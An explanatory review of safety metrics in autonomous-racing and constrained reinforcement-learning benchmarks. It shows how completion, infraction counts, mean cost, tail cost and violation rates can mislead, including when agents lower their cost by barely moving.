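The equation holds only if each failed segment involves exactly one infraction and both numbers come from the same driving. The time limit can break the first condition. Under the rules in the starter kit for AIcrowd's *Learn to Race Challenge*, evaluation stops at the limit and the metrics cover performance up to that point. A car that runs out of time therefore fails its remaining segments with no infractions in them. This could explain one entry at Las Vegas, which completed 10 percent of its segments with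 only 4.3 infractions. At its average speed of 4.5 km/h, it would have covered just 15 percent of the course in the time allowed. But the limit is unlikely to explain the two Thruxton entries with too few infractions, because they averaged 53 and 60 km/h, fast enough to finish a lap in well under 300 seconds.

Software errors are another possible explanation. AIcrowd's list of changes to the challenge code includes a fix for cars that restarted facing the wrong way after a failed segment, which had led to incorrect segment metrics. jon_francis, a contributor to the code, also submitted fixes for a wrongly calculated metric and for cars that did not restart correctly. AIcrowd warned that some earlier submissions needed re-evaluation, but it is unclear whether any errors remained in the published table.

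Seven of the nine entries that do not fit have exactly one infraction too many, whether they failed one segment or five. A counter that added one spurious infraction to any lap with a restart would produce this pattern. No published source confirms this, but restarts have caused false penalties elsewhere. In a forum thread titled *Video restuls seems to show that it's using baseline controller* (2022), the organisers of the Generalized RAcing Intelligence Competition traced a disputed lane penalty to the forced repositioning of a car after a collision.

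The sources disagree about which driving the Las Vegas infraction count covers. Francis and colleagues and AIcrowd both define it as the number of infractions during the one-hour practice period. Success rate comes from the laps driven afterwards, so under this definition the two numbers need not be consistent. *Learn 2 Rage* describes a score that considers infractions in both periods. All eight entries with perfect success rates at Las Vegas list zero infractions, which is easiest to explain if the count covers only the final laps. However, the *Learn 2 Rage* team drove conservatively during practice, and other teams may have done the same, which could also explain the zeros.

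Until someone settles these questions, success rate is the more reliable column for comparing entries. The infraction counts are reliable enough to separate a clean run from a poor one, but a difference of one or two infractions between entries may mean nothing.

### What completion leaves out

Episode completion does not measure how severe a failure was. A car that slides two wheels onto the grass at low speed after 500 metres scores 13 percent at Thruxton. A car that hits a barrier at full speed in the last corner may score over 95 percent. The second accident could destroy a real car and injure people, but it scores far higher because it happened later. Segment success rate removes the advantage of crashing late, but still counts both accidents equally.

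Near misses don't lower a car's episode completion score. A car that passes within centimetres of a wall on every lap gets the same 100 percent score as one that stays two metres away, if both finish the episode. The closer car has much less room for error if the tyres lose grip or the camera image is poor. Herman and colleagues describe the human experts' racing lines as aggressive and risky because the drivers often cut corners with their wheels nearly off the drivable area, yet the experts have perfect completion scores.

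Evaluation scores also omit crashes during training. The infraction count for the practice hour partly makes up for this, but it excludes anything that happened while teams developed their agents on their own computers.

Trajectory admissibility, the original benchmark's metric for driving with one wheel off the track, has the formula

$$\alpha = 1-\sqrt{\frac{t_u}{t_e}}$$

where *t*ᵤ is the total time spent with exactly one wheel outside the drivable area and *t*ₑ is the duration of the episode. A car that never puts a wheel outside scores 1. The square root makes the metric sensitive to brief excursions: a car that spends 1 percent of its time with a wheel outside scores 0.90, and one that spends 4 percent scores 0.80.

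This metric can give a car that crashes a higher score than one that finishes. A car that drives cleanly for 60 seconds and then runs straight off the track may have exactly one wheel outside for only 0.2 seconds before the second wheel follows and the episode ends, which gives it a score of 0.94. A car that finishes the lap in 90 seconds, with one wheel over the edge for one second in total, scores 0.89. The first car receives almost no penalty for leaving the track completely, and it can't be penalised on the remaining corners because it never reaches them.

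Chen and colleagues similarly warn that admissibility is most meaningful for agents with high completion, because an agent without a safety controller may quickly drive out of bounds and spend less time in the positions that the metric penalises. Their agent without a safety controller scored 0.94 on admissibility and completed 62 percent of a lap, while the agent with the learned controller scored 0.91 and completed 80 percent. The difference in admissibility is about as large as the spread between runs, so it is weak evidence of this effect.

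Crashing almost immediately does not raise the score, because even a brief excursion takes up a large share of such a short episode. Herman and colleagues' random driver lasted 14 seconds on average at Thruxton and scored only 0.81. Scores are most inflated for cars that drive cleanly for a while and then fail outright, or that stand still.

### A car that stopped and a car that steered at random

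A passive policy avoids infractions by moving little or not attempting the task. Herman and colleagues' learning agent had such a policy on the Las Vegas circuit. It stopped a third of the way round to avoid leaving the track, even though its reward encouraged progress and it had had an hour to adapt.

The agent found a way not to crash, but it completed only 11.8 percent of its three-lap episodes. Reading that score as distance survived would wrongly suggest that the car crashed about every 700 metres. The low score is a fair measure of whether the car can lap a circuit safely, but a misleading measure of how likely it is to hit something.

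Admissibility errs in the opposite direction. The stopped agent scored 0.95 at Las Vegas, while the human experts scored 0.88. Converted back into time, these scores mean that the humans had one wheel outside for about 2.5 seconds over three laps, or 0.85 seconds per lap. The agent had one wheel outside for about 0.27 seconds over 35 percent of a lap, or the equivalent of 0.78 seconds per lap. Given the rounding in the published figures, the two rates are about the same. The agent scored higher mainly because it was slow and spent part of the episode standing still, which increased *t*ₑ without adding to *t*ᵤ.

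The 2022 rules count insufficient progress as a safety infraction. This prevents a stationary car from having a clean record, but it puts stopping in the same category as hitting a wall. Researchers could avoid the confusion by reporting how many episodes ended because the car left the track, collided, made too little progress or finished.

This type of agent could do better at Las Vegas than stop. The Learn-to-Race code repository describes an agent that uses the same learning algorithm and, after training from scratch for 1,000 episodes, consistently laps the circuit in under two minutes. The original rules also included a safeguard against passive agents. To qualify for the final evaluation, an agent had to complete at least one lap during the practice hour, with its acceleration capped at half the maximum.

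In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a car with no driving skill scored well on completion. They paired a driver that chose its steering and acceleration at random with a safety controller derived from a simple model of the car. With a safety margin of 4.2 metres, the combination completed an average of 63.6 percent of a lap of Thruxton, compared with 0.5 percent for the random driver alone. Results varied widely between runs, with a spread of 39 points, and elsewhere in the paper they report a figure above 80 percent for the same margin.

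The random driver had an episode completion of 63.6 percent, slightly higher than the 61.6 percent of the trained agent without a safety controller. These figures correctly describe how far each car got before failing, but the random driver averaged 11.7 km/h and the trained agent 48.0 km/h, so they were hardly attempting the same task. Under the 2022 challenge's time limit, which was based on an average speed of 30 km/h, the scores would have reflected this difference, because a car averaging 11.7 km/h can cover at most 39 percent of the lap before time runs out.

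### Completion and unsafe time in recent competitions

Some racing competitions now use completion as an entry requirement instead of a score. In AutoDRIVE Ecosystem's *RoboRacer Sim Racing League @ ICRA 2026*, each team's car must first complete multiple laps of a practice track without hitting its boundaries. Teams then race against the clock on a track they have not seen.

Requiring several clean laps in a row is much more demanding than requiring a high average completion. Under the constant-rate assumption, the driver that averages 80 percent of a lap would have a 25 percent chance of finishing three laps at Thruxton and only a 1 percent chance of finishing ten. It would need to average no more than about one infraction every 55 km, or a one-lap completion of 97 percent, to have an even chance of finishing ten. The ten-lap format on Wizwand's Yas Marina leaderboard is therefore a fairly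 strict test of reliability, although a car that passes it may still have come close to crashing.

Measures of unsafe time can catch some of those close calls. The two measures on Wizwand's Berlin Tempelhof leaderboard appear to track fast rotation and sideways sliding, which can warn of a loss of control before the car leaves the road. The fastest method on the leaderboard recorded a full lap time, but also unsafe time on both measures. Completion alone would not have distinguished it from a method whose car kept its grip throughout the lap.

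## Accumulated cost, violation rates and worst episodes

In Learn-to-Race, an episode ends when the car puts two wheels off the track. Many other benchmarks let the agent continue after an unsafe event and add the event to a running total called the episodic cost. An evaluator who runs 100 episodes this way gets 100 totals and has to decide how to summarise them.

### Five summaries of the same episodes

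Suppose a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten, and the budget *d* is 25. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use this example to show how far the average can be from the worst episodes. With *N* episodes and a cost of *Cᵢ* in episode *i*, the common measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
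| Mean episodic cost | $\bar{C}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | 10 |
| Normalised cost | $\bar{C}/d$ | 0.4 |
| Violation rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i>d]$ | 10% |
| Violation magnitude | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max(C_i-d,\,0)$ | 7.5 |
| Tail cost (CVaR), worst 10% | $\frac{1}{0.1N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst }0.1N} C_i$ | 100 |

The symbol **1**[...] equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The violation magnitude here counts episodes within budget as zero. Averaging over only the ten episodes that exceed the budget would give 75, so a reader needs to know which version a table uses.

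Papers do not always state whether the average violation magnitude includes safe cases. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists an algorithm that violated the constraint 65.5 percent of the time, with a magnitude of 12.5 and an average cost of 35.0. If the budget was 25, the magnitude must count safe cases as zero. If it covered only the violating cases, the average cost could be at most 33.2, which is the budget plus 65.5 percent of 12.5.

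The measures can rank policies in opposite orders:

| Policy | Mean cost | Violation rate | Violation magnitude | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten episodes in 100 cost 100, the rest nothing | 10 | 10% | 7.5 | 100 |
| Every episode costs 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Every episode costs 26 | 26 | 100% | 1 | 26 |
| Ten episodes in 100 cost 250, the rest nothing | 25 | 10% | 22.5 | 250 |

Only the policy that costs 26 every time has a mean cost over budget, but it is far safer than the policy with occasional costs of 250 when measured by tail cost.

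For a random episode cost *C*, Tetteh and Fleming define the tail cost through the quantile function *F*⁻¹(*u*), the cost that a fraction *u* of episodes do not exceed:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The mean is the same integral taken from 0 to 1, without the division by α. Costs are never negative, so the mean is at least α times the tail cost. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can therefore be at most ten times the overall mean, and it reaches that limit when all the cost falls in those episodes, as in the example.

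Policies with different worst episodes can also have the same tail cost. If one episode in 100 costs 1,000 and the other 99 cost nothing, the mean is 10 and the tail cost is 100, the same as in the original example. The violation rate is 1 percent for this policy and 10 percent for the original, so the policy with the worse accident looks safer by that measure.

### When a benchmark calls a policy safe

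Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with costs, in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023. According to *CRAX*, the two established the tasks on which researchers commonly compare algorithms. Researchers usually report the average return and average cost on these tasks. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) is a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule that a policy is safe on DSRL if its normalised cost, averaged over the evaluation episodes, is at most 1.

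Under this rule, a policy can be unsafe for an entire episode and still pass. If each unsafe step costs one unit and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a policy that is unsafe at every step of one episode in 40, and safe in the rest, averages exactly 25. Keswani and colleagues point out that the rule doesn't check whether a policy satisfies the constraint in each state. They trained their agent, FOCAL, with estimates of safety in individual states, but evaluated it by average cost to allow comparison with earlier methods.

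Averaging over training runs can also hide an unsafe run. Keswani and colleagues list FOCAL as safe on the CarGoal2 task, with a mean normalised cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10 across three runs. Because costs can't be negative, a spread that large means that one run had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two had costs near zero. Someone who trained the agent once would have had about a one in three chance of getting the unsafe version.

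The budget also varies. *CRAX* uses 25, as do Tetteh and Fleming, while Keswani and colleagues use 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for others. The example policy, with a mean cost of 10, would have a normalised cost of 0.4, 1.0 or 2.0 under these budgets. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a single policy against several limits, noting that safety requirements differ between deployments. Readers can similarly compare a policy with several budgets when a results table gives the raw mean cost as well as the normalised one.

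A budget can also be too loose to be a useful test. On the easiest level of *CRAX*, PPO, an algorithm that ignores costs, stayed within budget on two of the eight tasks. Staying within budget on those tasks therefore doesn't show that a constrained agent can respect a constraint.

Training and evaluation often measure cost differently. Many algorithms train on a discounted cost, in which a cost *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ typically 0.99. Evaluators then report the undiscounted sum. An agent that incurs 0.25 units at each of 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 25, which is on budget, and an undiscounted cost of 250. Discounting also gives late violations almost no weight. Measured from the start of the episode, 100 unsafe steps at the beginning count for about 63 units, while 100 at the end count for less than 0.01.

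This mismatch is smaller when the algorithm sets its penalty using the total undiscounted costs of recent episodes. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports undiscounted costs between 22.0 and 30.5 for PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm, on nine tasks with a budget of 25. Those costs would be unlikely to fall so close to 25 if training had limited only the discounted sum to that amount. Discounting still affects the agent's predictions of future cost, which guide its actions.

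### Worst episodes under standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured how bad the worst episodes were for five standard algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot has to reach goals without entering hazards. The algorithms all aim to keep the *mean* cost within budget. The three with "Lagrangian" in their names do so by subtracting a penalty from the return:

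$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Here *J_R* is the expected return, *J_C* is the expected cost, and λ is the strength of the penalty, which the algorithm raises while the mean cost is over budget. The adjustment depends on the mean cost and not on how the cost is spread over episodes, so the method does not specifically target the worst episodes.

After training, each policy drove the robot for 100 episodes with its randomness switched off and a new layout every time. Tetteh and Fleming calculated the mean and tail cost for each run and then averaged over runs:

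| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget | Return | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
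| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |

The tail cost ranges from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but in eight of the nine rows the mean cost is also about twice the budget or more, so the means alone would have been enough to reject those policies. For SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the 90 episodes outside the worst tenth had an average cost of about 40, which is also over budget.

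CPO is the only case in this table where the mean is misleading. Its mean cost of 19 passes the usual test, but its worst ten episodes in 100 averaged 139. The other 90 averaged under 6, so those ten accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. Both figures are averages over three runs, and one bad run could account for much of the difference.

Tetteh and Fleming found two similar cases on another task, PointPush1. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. OQ-SAC, which they adapted for the study, had a mean of 20 and a tail of 204. They give OQ-SAC's ratio of tail to mean as 10.2, slightly above the theoretical maximum of ten, presumably because they rounded the mean before dividing. Nearly all of OQ-SAC's cost must have fallen in the worst tenth of its episodes. Both algorithms earned returns of about zero, and CPO's return was about a ninth of what the best algorithms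 earned, so the clearest examples of a hidden tail come from agents that barely did the task.

The study is small, covering nine of the 15 possible combinations of algorithm and task with one to four runs each, and it trained for only one million steps. Belouadah and colleagues trained for ten million steps on a PointGoal task and report that PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 21.8 at a cost of 22.0, compared with a return of 10.2 at a cost of 55 in Tetteh and Fleming's table. Some of the high mean costs may therefore reflect unfinished training. Belouadah and colleagues don't report tail costs, so it is unknown whether longer training also shortens the tail. They report an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values, and they calculated it from results for the last 100 stages of training, not from single episodes. The interquartile mean cost of the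 100 episodes in the example would be zero.

### Attempts to control the tail

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail within budget on the navigation tasks while keeping the return high. They tested four approaches:

- **Feasibility gating.** A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The agent pursues return in states that the critic rates as safe, and minimises the predicted violation elsewhere.
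- **Budget as state.** The agent observes what fraction of its cost budget remains. Once it has overspent, each step brings a penalty in place of the normal reward.
- **Tail-driven penalty.** The algorithm adjusts the penalty using an estimate of the tail cost over the ten most recent training episodes, instead of the mean.
- **Per-state tail critic.** A critic predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost of each action, and the agent pays a penalty based on the highest ones.

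All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where the researchers repeated two of the approaches, the tail cost stayed between 200 and 420. The archive holds 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and one seed, so the repeated failure is better evidence than any single result. The tail-driven penalty may also have had a poor signal, because the worst tenth of ten episodes is only one episode.

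An agent that no longer attempts the task could still run up a cost of 130 by stopping in a hazard, because cost in these tasks accumulates for as long as the robot stays there. Tetteh and Fleming's plots for OQ-SAC show cost accumulating over long stretches of the worst navigation episodes. They suggest that hazards may occupy the states the robot needs to pass through, which would make it hard to penalise danger without penalising progress, but they did not test this explanation directly.

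The results were very different on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body must run forward and incurs one unit of cost for each time step above a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-Lagrangian had a tail cost of 597 and a return of 3,255, while OQ-SAC had a tail cost of zero and a return of 2,868. OQ-SAC also stayed within the tail budget on every seed for two of the other bodies and on four of five seeds for the third, where the remaining seed had a tail cost of 28.3.

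This success did not depend on OQ-SAC's special features. Versions without its tail-based penalty or without its exploration method also kept the tail within budget on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested them. SAC-Lagrangian did too when they trained it to a mean cost of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though they tried this with only one seed. Aiming for a lower mean is a sound approach because a mean of 2.5 or less guarantees a tail cost of 25 or less.

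Tetteh and Fleming argue that an agent can control the tail of its cost distribution when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. A running agent can produce them by keeping its speed just under the limit. On HalfCheetah, all 200 of OQ-SAC's test episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1 only 7 percent were within budget, and on PointGoal2 the safe episodes had almost no return.

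They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed:

| Hazards | Return | Violation rate | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 10% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 6% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 66% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 37% | 397.2 |

The tail cost mostly rises with the number of hazards, but it exceeds the budget at every setting, so the experiment doesn't locate a point where control becomes impossible. Each locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, while no navigation task did, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the result.

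The same table shows why a violation rate should be reported with a measure of how large the violations are. With two hazards, only six episodes in 100 went over budget, but their average cost must have been at least 177 to produce a tail cost of 116. Increasing the number of hazards from eight to 16 lowered the violation rate from 66 to 37 percent but more than doubled the tail cost.

### Safety on the way to the final policy

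These figures describe a finished policy and leave out violations during training. Vignola and colleagues observe that many algorithms for constrained tasks ensure safety only after training has converged. Their stricter requirement is that every policy used in training stay within budget, but this applies to the expected cost, so a single training episode may still exceed the budget.

*CRAX* measures safety during training by cumulative violation. If *Ĉ*(*t*) is the policy's average episodic cost after *t* training steps, and training runs from *T*₀ to *T*₁, then

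$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat{C}(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

Suppose an agent's cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards, with a budget of 25. It exceeds the budget by 50 for a fifth of the time, an average excess of 10. Dividing by the budget gives a cumulative violation of 0.4. A second agent that stays at 20 throughout scores zero, although both agents end at a cost of 20. The first agent's later period under budget does not offset the earlier excess, because the formula counts only costs above the budget.

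The formula divides by the length of training, so an agent that trains ten times as long with the same average excess does ten times the damage but gets the same score. It also uses average costs, so a policy with rare but severe episodes could score zero throughout training.

In the *CRAX* experiments, P3O learned fastest on average among the four methods compared, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except one. P3O, which increases a penalty when the agent exceeds the budget, had an average learning speed score of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated human figure has to run below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the whole budget. All four methods finished within budget on that task, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it during training.

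Belouadah and colleagues propose three other measures, calculated from the average cost in each epoch, a block of 20,000 training steps. Violation frequency is the share of epochs over budget, excluding the first 30 percent of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within budget. Reward preservation is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it. These measures use the cost of the episodes the agent trains on, so they come closer to recording actual damage than tests run alongside training do.

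They compared their own algorithm, CSPO, with PPO-Lagrangian and others. CSPO adds a correction when the agent is over budget, scaled to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. Two of the tasks compare as follows:

| | Ant: CSPO | Ant: PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal: CSPO | PointGoal: PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 3,232 | 3,134 | 23.8 | 21.8 |
| Final cost | 24.5 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 22.0 |
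| Number of violations | 123 | 122 | 66 | 112 |
| Time to safety (epochs) | 5.2 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| Reward preservation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On Ant, a four-legged runner, the two algorithms ended with nearly the same return and cost, but PPO-Lagrangian took almost three times as long to recover from a violation. CSPO still spent no less time over budget. The violation counts must be numbers of epochs, because 122 separate violations of 14 epochs each would not fit into the 500 epochs of training. Dividing these counts by the average recovery time suggests about 24 short violations for CSPO and nine long ones for PPO-Lagrangian. Short violations are preferable if harm builds up while a machine stays over its limit, as when a motor overheats. If each unsafe episode does separate damage, the two algorithms did about equally badly on Ant. On PointGoal, CSPO recovered faster and spent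 less time over budget.

Violation frequency and time to safety need an accompanying measure of magnitude, because an epoch average of 25.1 counts as a violation just as much as one of 100. In Zhang and colleagues' results on the CarPush task, one algorithm violated the constraint 42 percent of the time with a magnitude of 11.7, and another did so 52 percent of the time with a magnitude of 7.3. The two algorithms had almost equal average costs, at 29.2 and 28.4.

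Reward preservation is the least informative of the three measures because it is close to 1 for most algorithms on most tasks and becomes unstable when returns are small. On CarButton, where CSPO's final return was only 0.7, the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.35 across seeds.

### What the cost function leaves out

Each of these measures can only summarise what the cost function recorded. Whether a cost is binary (on or off) or grows with the violation can reverse a ranking. *CRAX* offers both versions for breaking a speed limit τ at speed *v*:

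$$c_{\text{binary}}=w\,\mathbf{1}[v>\tau]\qquad\qquad c_{\text{graded}}=w\,\max(0,\,v-\tau)$$

Suppose *w* is 1. One agent exceeds the limit by 0.05 m/s for 100 steps, and another exceeds it by 2 m/s for 10 steps. Their binary costs are 100 and 10, so only the second agent is within a budget of 25. Their graded costs are 5 and 20, which reverses their order. Tail cost doesn't correct this, because it selects the worst episodes using the same cost function. With the binary cost, episodes in which the agent drove slightly too fast for a long time would fill the tail.

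Costs based on contact, like episode completion, do not record near misses. *CRAX* also has a proximity cost, which for a round hazard of radius *r* is proportional to max(0, 1 − *D*/*r*), where *D* is the distance from the hazard's centre. It rises from zero at the edge to its maximum at the centre. Because the cost is zero outside the edge, a designer who wants to record near misses has to make the hazard larger than the object it surrounds. In racing, this would mean adding a cost for driving within, say, a metre of a wall. That would reveal a car that often came close to crashing, but it would also penalise using the full width of the track, as human experts do.

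How much unsafe time a budget allows also depends on the simulator. In *CRAX*, one step lasts 0.008 seconds for the simplest robot and 0.05 seconds for the four-legged one. If each unsafe step costs one unit, a budget of 25 allows the first robot 0.2 seconds of violation and the second 1.25 seconds, though both are 2.5 percent of a 1,000-step episode. Episodes that end early also accumulate less cost. At one unit per step, a runner that falls over after 20 steps can't exceed a budget of 25, however fast it ran.

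### The case for reporting the mean

Researchers have good reasons to keep using mean cost despite these objections. It is simple to calculate and uses every episode, whereas a tail cost based on the worst ten of 100 episodes is noisier. It also measures what most constrained algorithms try to control, so researchers can use it to check whether an algorithm met its objective. If the mean and tail costs are both high, optimisation may have failed, but if only the tail cost is high, the policy has met its objective and the designer should change that objective.

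The mean is also the right quantity for some purposes. If cost stands for repair bills, a company that runs thousands of episodes will pay close to the mean times the number of episodes, however the bills are distributed. Part of the objection to averages is an objection to cost functions that count a severe accident as equal to a few minor ones. If the cost function penalized severe accidents heavily enough, they would raise the mean when they occurred. But designers rarely know how large the penalty should be, and some harms are unacceptable even when the average is low, because a passenger in one of the ten bad episodes gets no benefit from the 90 clean ones.

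A very low mean cost can be enough to show that the worst tenth of episodes are within budget on average. OQ-SAC's mean cost on Hopper, a one-legged runner, was 0.1, so its worst tenth of episodes averaged at most about 1. The mean is least informative when it lies between a tenth of the budget and the full budget, because the average for the worst tenth could then be within budget or as high as ten times the budget. Constrained algorithms tend to finish in this range because they are not designed to trade return for lower cost once the mean is within budget. In the results of Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO finished with a mean cost between 23 and 25 on five of nine tasks.

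Tetteh and Fleming recommend reporting the tail cost together with how often safe episodes occur and how much return they earn. This requires no extra driving, because evaluators already need each episode's cost and return to calculate the means.

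## Reading speed and safety together

An agent can lower its safety cost by doing less of its task and raise its speed by taking more risk. A low cost is therefore a good result only if the agent also made progress, and a high speed only if the car stayed on the road. If a car parks partway round a circuit, its completion score will show it. Passive behaviour is harder to detect when it affects only some episodes or when all the agents being compared barely move.

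### Low cost on a route that no agent finished

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), a separate study from the pair's work on tail costs, tested whether an image model could make driving agents safer. The model was CLIP, which is pretrained and scores how well an image matches a sentence. The agent earned a small reward bonus when images of its car matched descriptions of good driving. The baseline was PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained algorithm that the agent extends.

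One of their tasks was a simulated race track with walls, 200 barriers and seven goals to reach in order. Touching a wall or barrier incurs cost, and an episode lasts 40 simulated seconds. In 1,000 test episodes, no car reached even the first goal. The average results for six methods, with distances in the simulator's own units, were:

| Method | Distance driven | Progress towards goal | Cost | Cost per unit of distance |
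|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342 | 60 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 1.05 | 86 | 25 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 39 | 17 |
| CLIP bonus | 1.91 | 0.57 | 22 | 11 |
| CLIP bonus and penalty term | 2.14 | 0.55 | 23 | 11 |
| CLIP bonus, penalty term and confidence weighting | 2.31 | 0.40 | 16 | 7 |

The confidence-weighted agent had a cost of 16 against a budget of 25, but it made less progress than any other method. A table that reported only cost would make it look like a clear success. Across the six methods, cost correlated with both distance driven (0.98) and progress (0.99), and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost largely reflects less movement.

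Distance explains only part of the difference in cost. PPO drove about 2.5 times as far as the confidence-weighted agent but incurred 22 times the cost. Tetteh and Fleming note that PPO and PPO-Lagrangian account for much of the correlation between cost and distance. The other four agents drove similar distances, yet their costs differed by a factor of 2.5. Across single episodes, the correlation was only 0.38. The track may also get harder as a car advances, because the simulator places barriers about ten times as often near the goals as elsewhere. These costs therefore can't show which agent drives most safely.

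One training run accidentally saved only its initial, untrained policy, which the researchers evaluated but then excluded from the averages. This policy made 1.09 units of progress, more than the average for any trained method except PPO, and had a cost of 308. Training had therefore taught the constrained agents to avoid contact but not to follow the route.

The return can expose a passive agent only if it measures performance on the task. Reaching one goal is worth 10 points on this track, and the six methods averaged between 0.1 and 1.5, so their returns correctly indicate failure. The returns in the training logs were much higher because they included the CLIP bonus. One agent logged a return of 63.9, of which 63.6 came from the bonus.

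### Fewer catastrophes, or less driving?

Tetteh and Fleming also tested their agent in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic. Episodes continue after a collision or a departure from the road. They call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100 units, which is four times the budget. On the Hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, they trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 episodes. The catastrophe rate was 31.6 percent for the baseline and 19.4 percent for the new agent.

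But 28.6 percent of the new agent's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 percent for the baseline. An agent that sits still or creeps along would produce such episodes. None of them can be a catastrophe, so they lower the catastrophe rate without any improvement in driving. Leaving them out gives a rough idea of their effect:

| | Baseline | New agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
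| Catastrophes, all episodes | 31.6% | 19.4% | 12.2 points |
| Cost-free episodes with low return | 5.2% | 28.6% | |
| Catastrophes, remaining episodes | 33.3% | 27.2% | 6.2 points |

This correction removes about half of the improvement, but it is imprecise because nobody knows how the new agent would have driven in the episodes where it was passive. There is also evidence that passivity is not the whole explanation, because the low-return episodes were concentrated in two of the ten training runs, while the catastrophe rate fell in nine of the ten matched pairs. However, repeat training runs of the same agent differed by almost as much as the improvement itself, and on the Easy setting the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0 to 32.7 percent.

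The bonus itself could encourage passivity, because a car does not have to move to receive it and it can add up to about 62 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this explanation.

They also report a correlation of −0.995 between mean return and mean cost across 36 training runs on the three settings, and suggest that lower cost may therefore reflect less movement. That explanation doesn't fit the figures. If return measured only progress, agents that moved less would have lower costs and lower returns, so the correlation would be positive. A motionless car also could not produce the study's average returns, which range from −307 to −845. The return almost certainly includes penalties for the same events that add to the cost.

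The size of the penalty can be estimated by fitting a straight line to the average results for the two methods on the three settings. On this line, return falls by about 4.7 points for each unit of cost, and an episode with no cost has a return of about 56 points. The correlation of −0.995 then mostly reflects the same collisions being counted in both totals, and it provides little information about movement.

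A higher return does not rule out passivity when the return includes safety penalties. The new agent's return on Hard rose from −653 to −468, an increase of 185 points. Its average cost fell by 45 units, which at 4.7 points each should have raised the return by about 210. The part of the return that comes from driving therefore seems to have fallen slightly, as one would expect if the agent was sometimes passive. This estimate is rough, and distance driven or the share of routes completed would be better evidence of passivity.

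### Plotting the trade-off

Researchers can plot speed against safety instead of combining them into one number. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Readers can discard the dominated agents regardless of how they weigh speed against safety, and then choose among the rest.

Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, provide suitable data. They trained agents to drive a simulated one-tenth-scale car around a track with three or four randomly placed obstacles. Every agent received one point for finishing a lap and lost one for crashing, and most received a further reward at each step. Some earned it for distance gained along a reference line. Others earned it for speed along the line, with a deduction for straying from it. The reference was either the centre of the track or a smoother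 racing line. The researchers then ran 1,000 laps with each agent:

| Reward design | Average lap (s) | Laps completed | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed along racing line | 8.8 | 94.3% | No |
| Speed along centreline | 9.4 | 99.9% | No |
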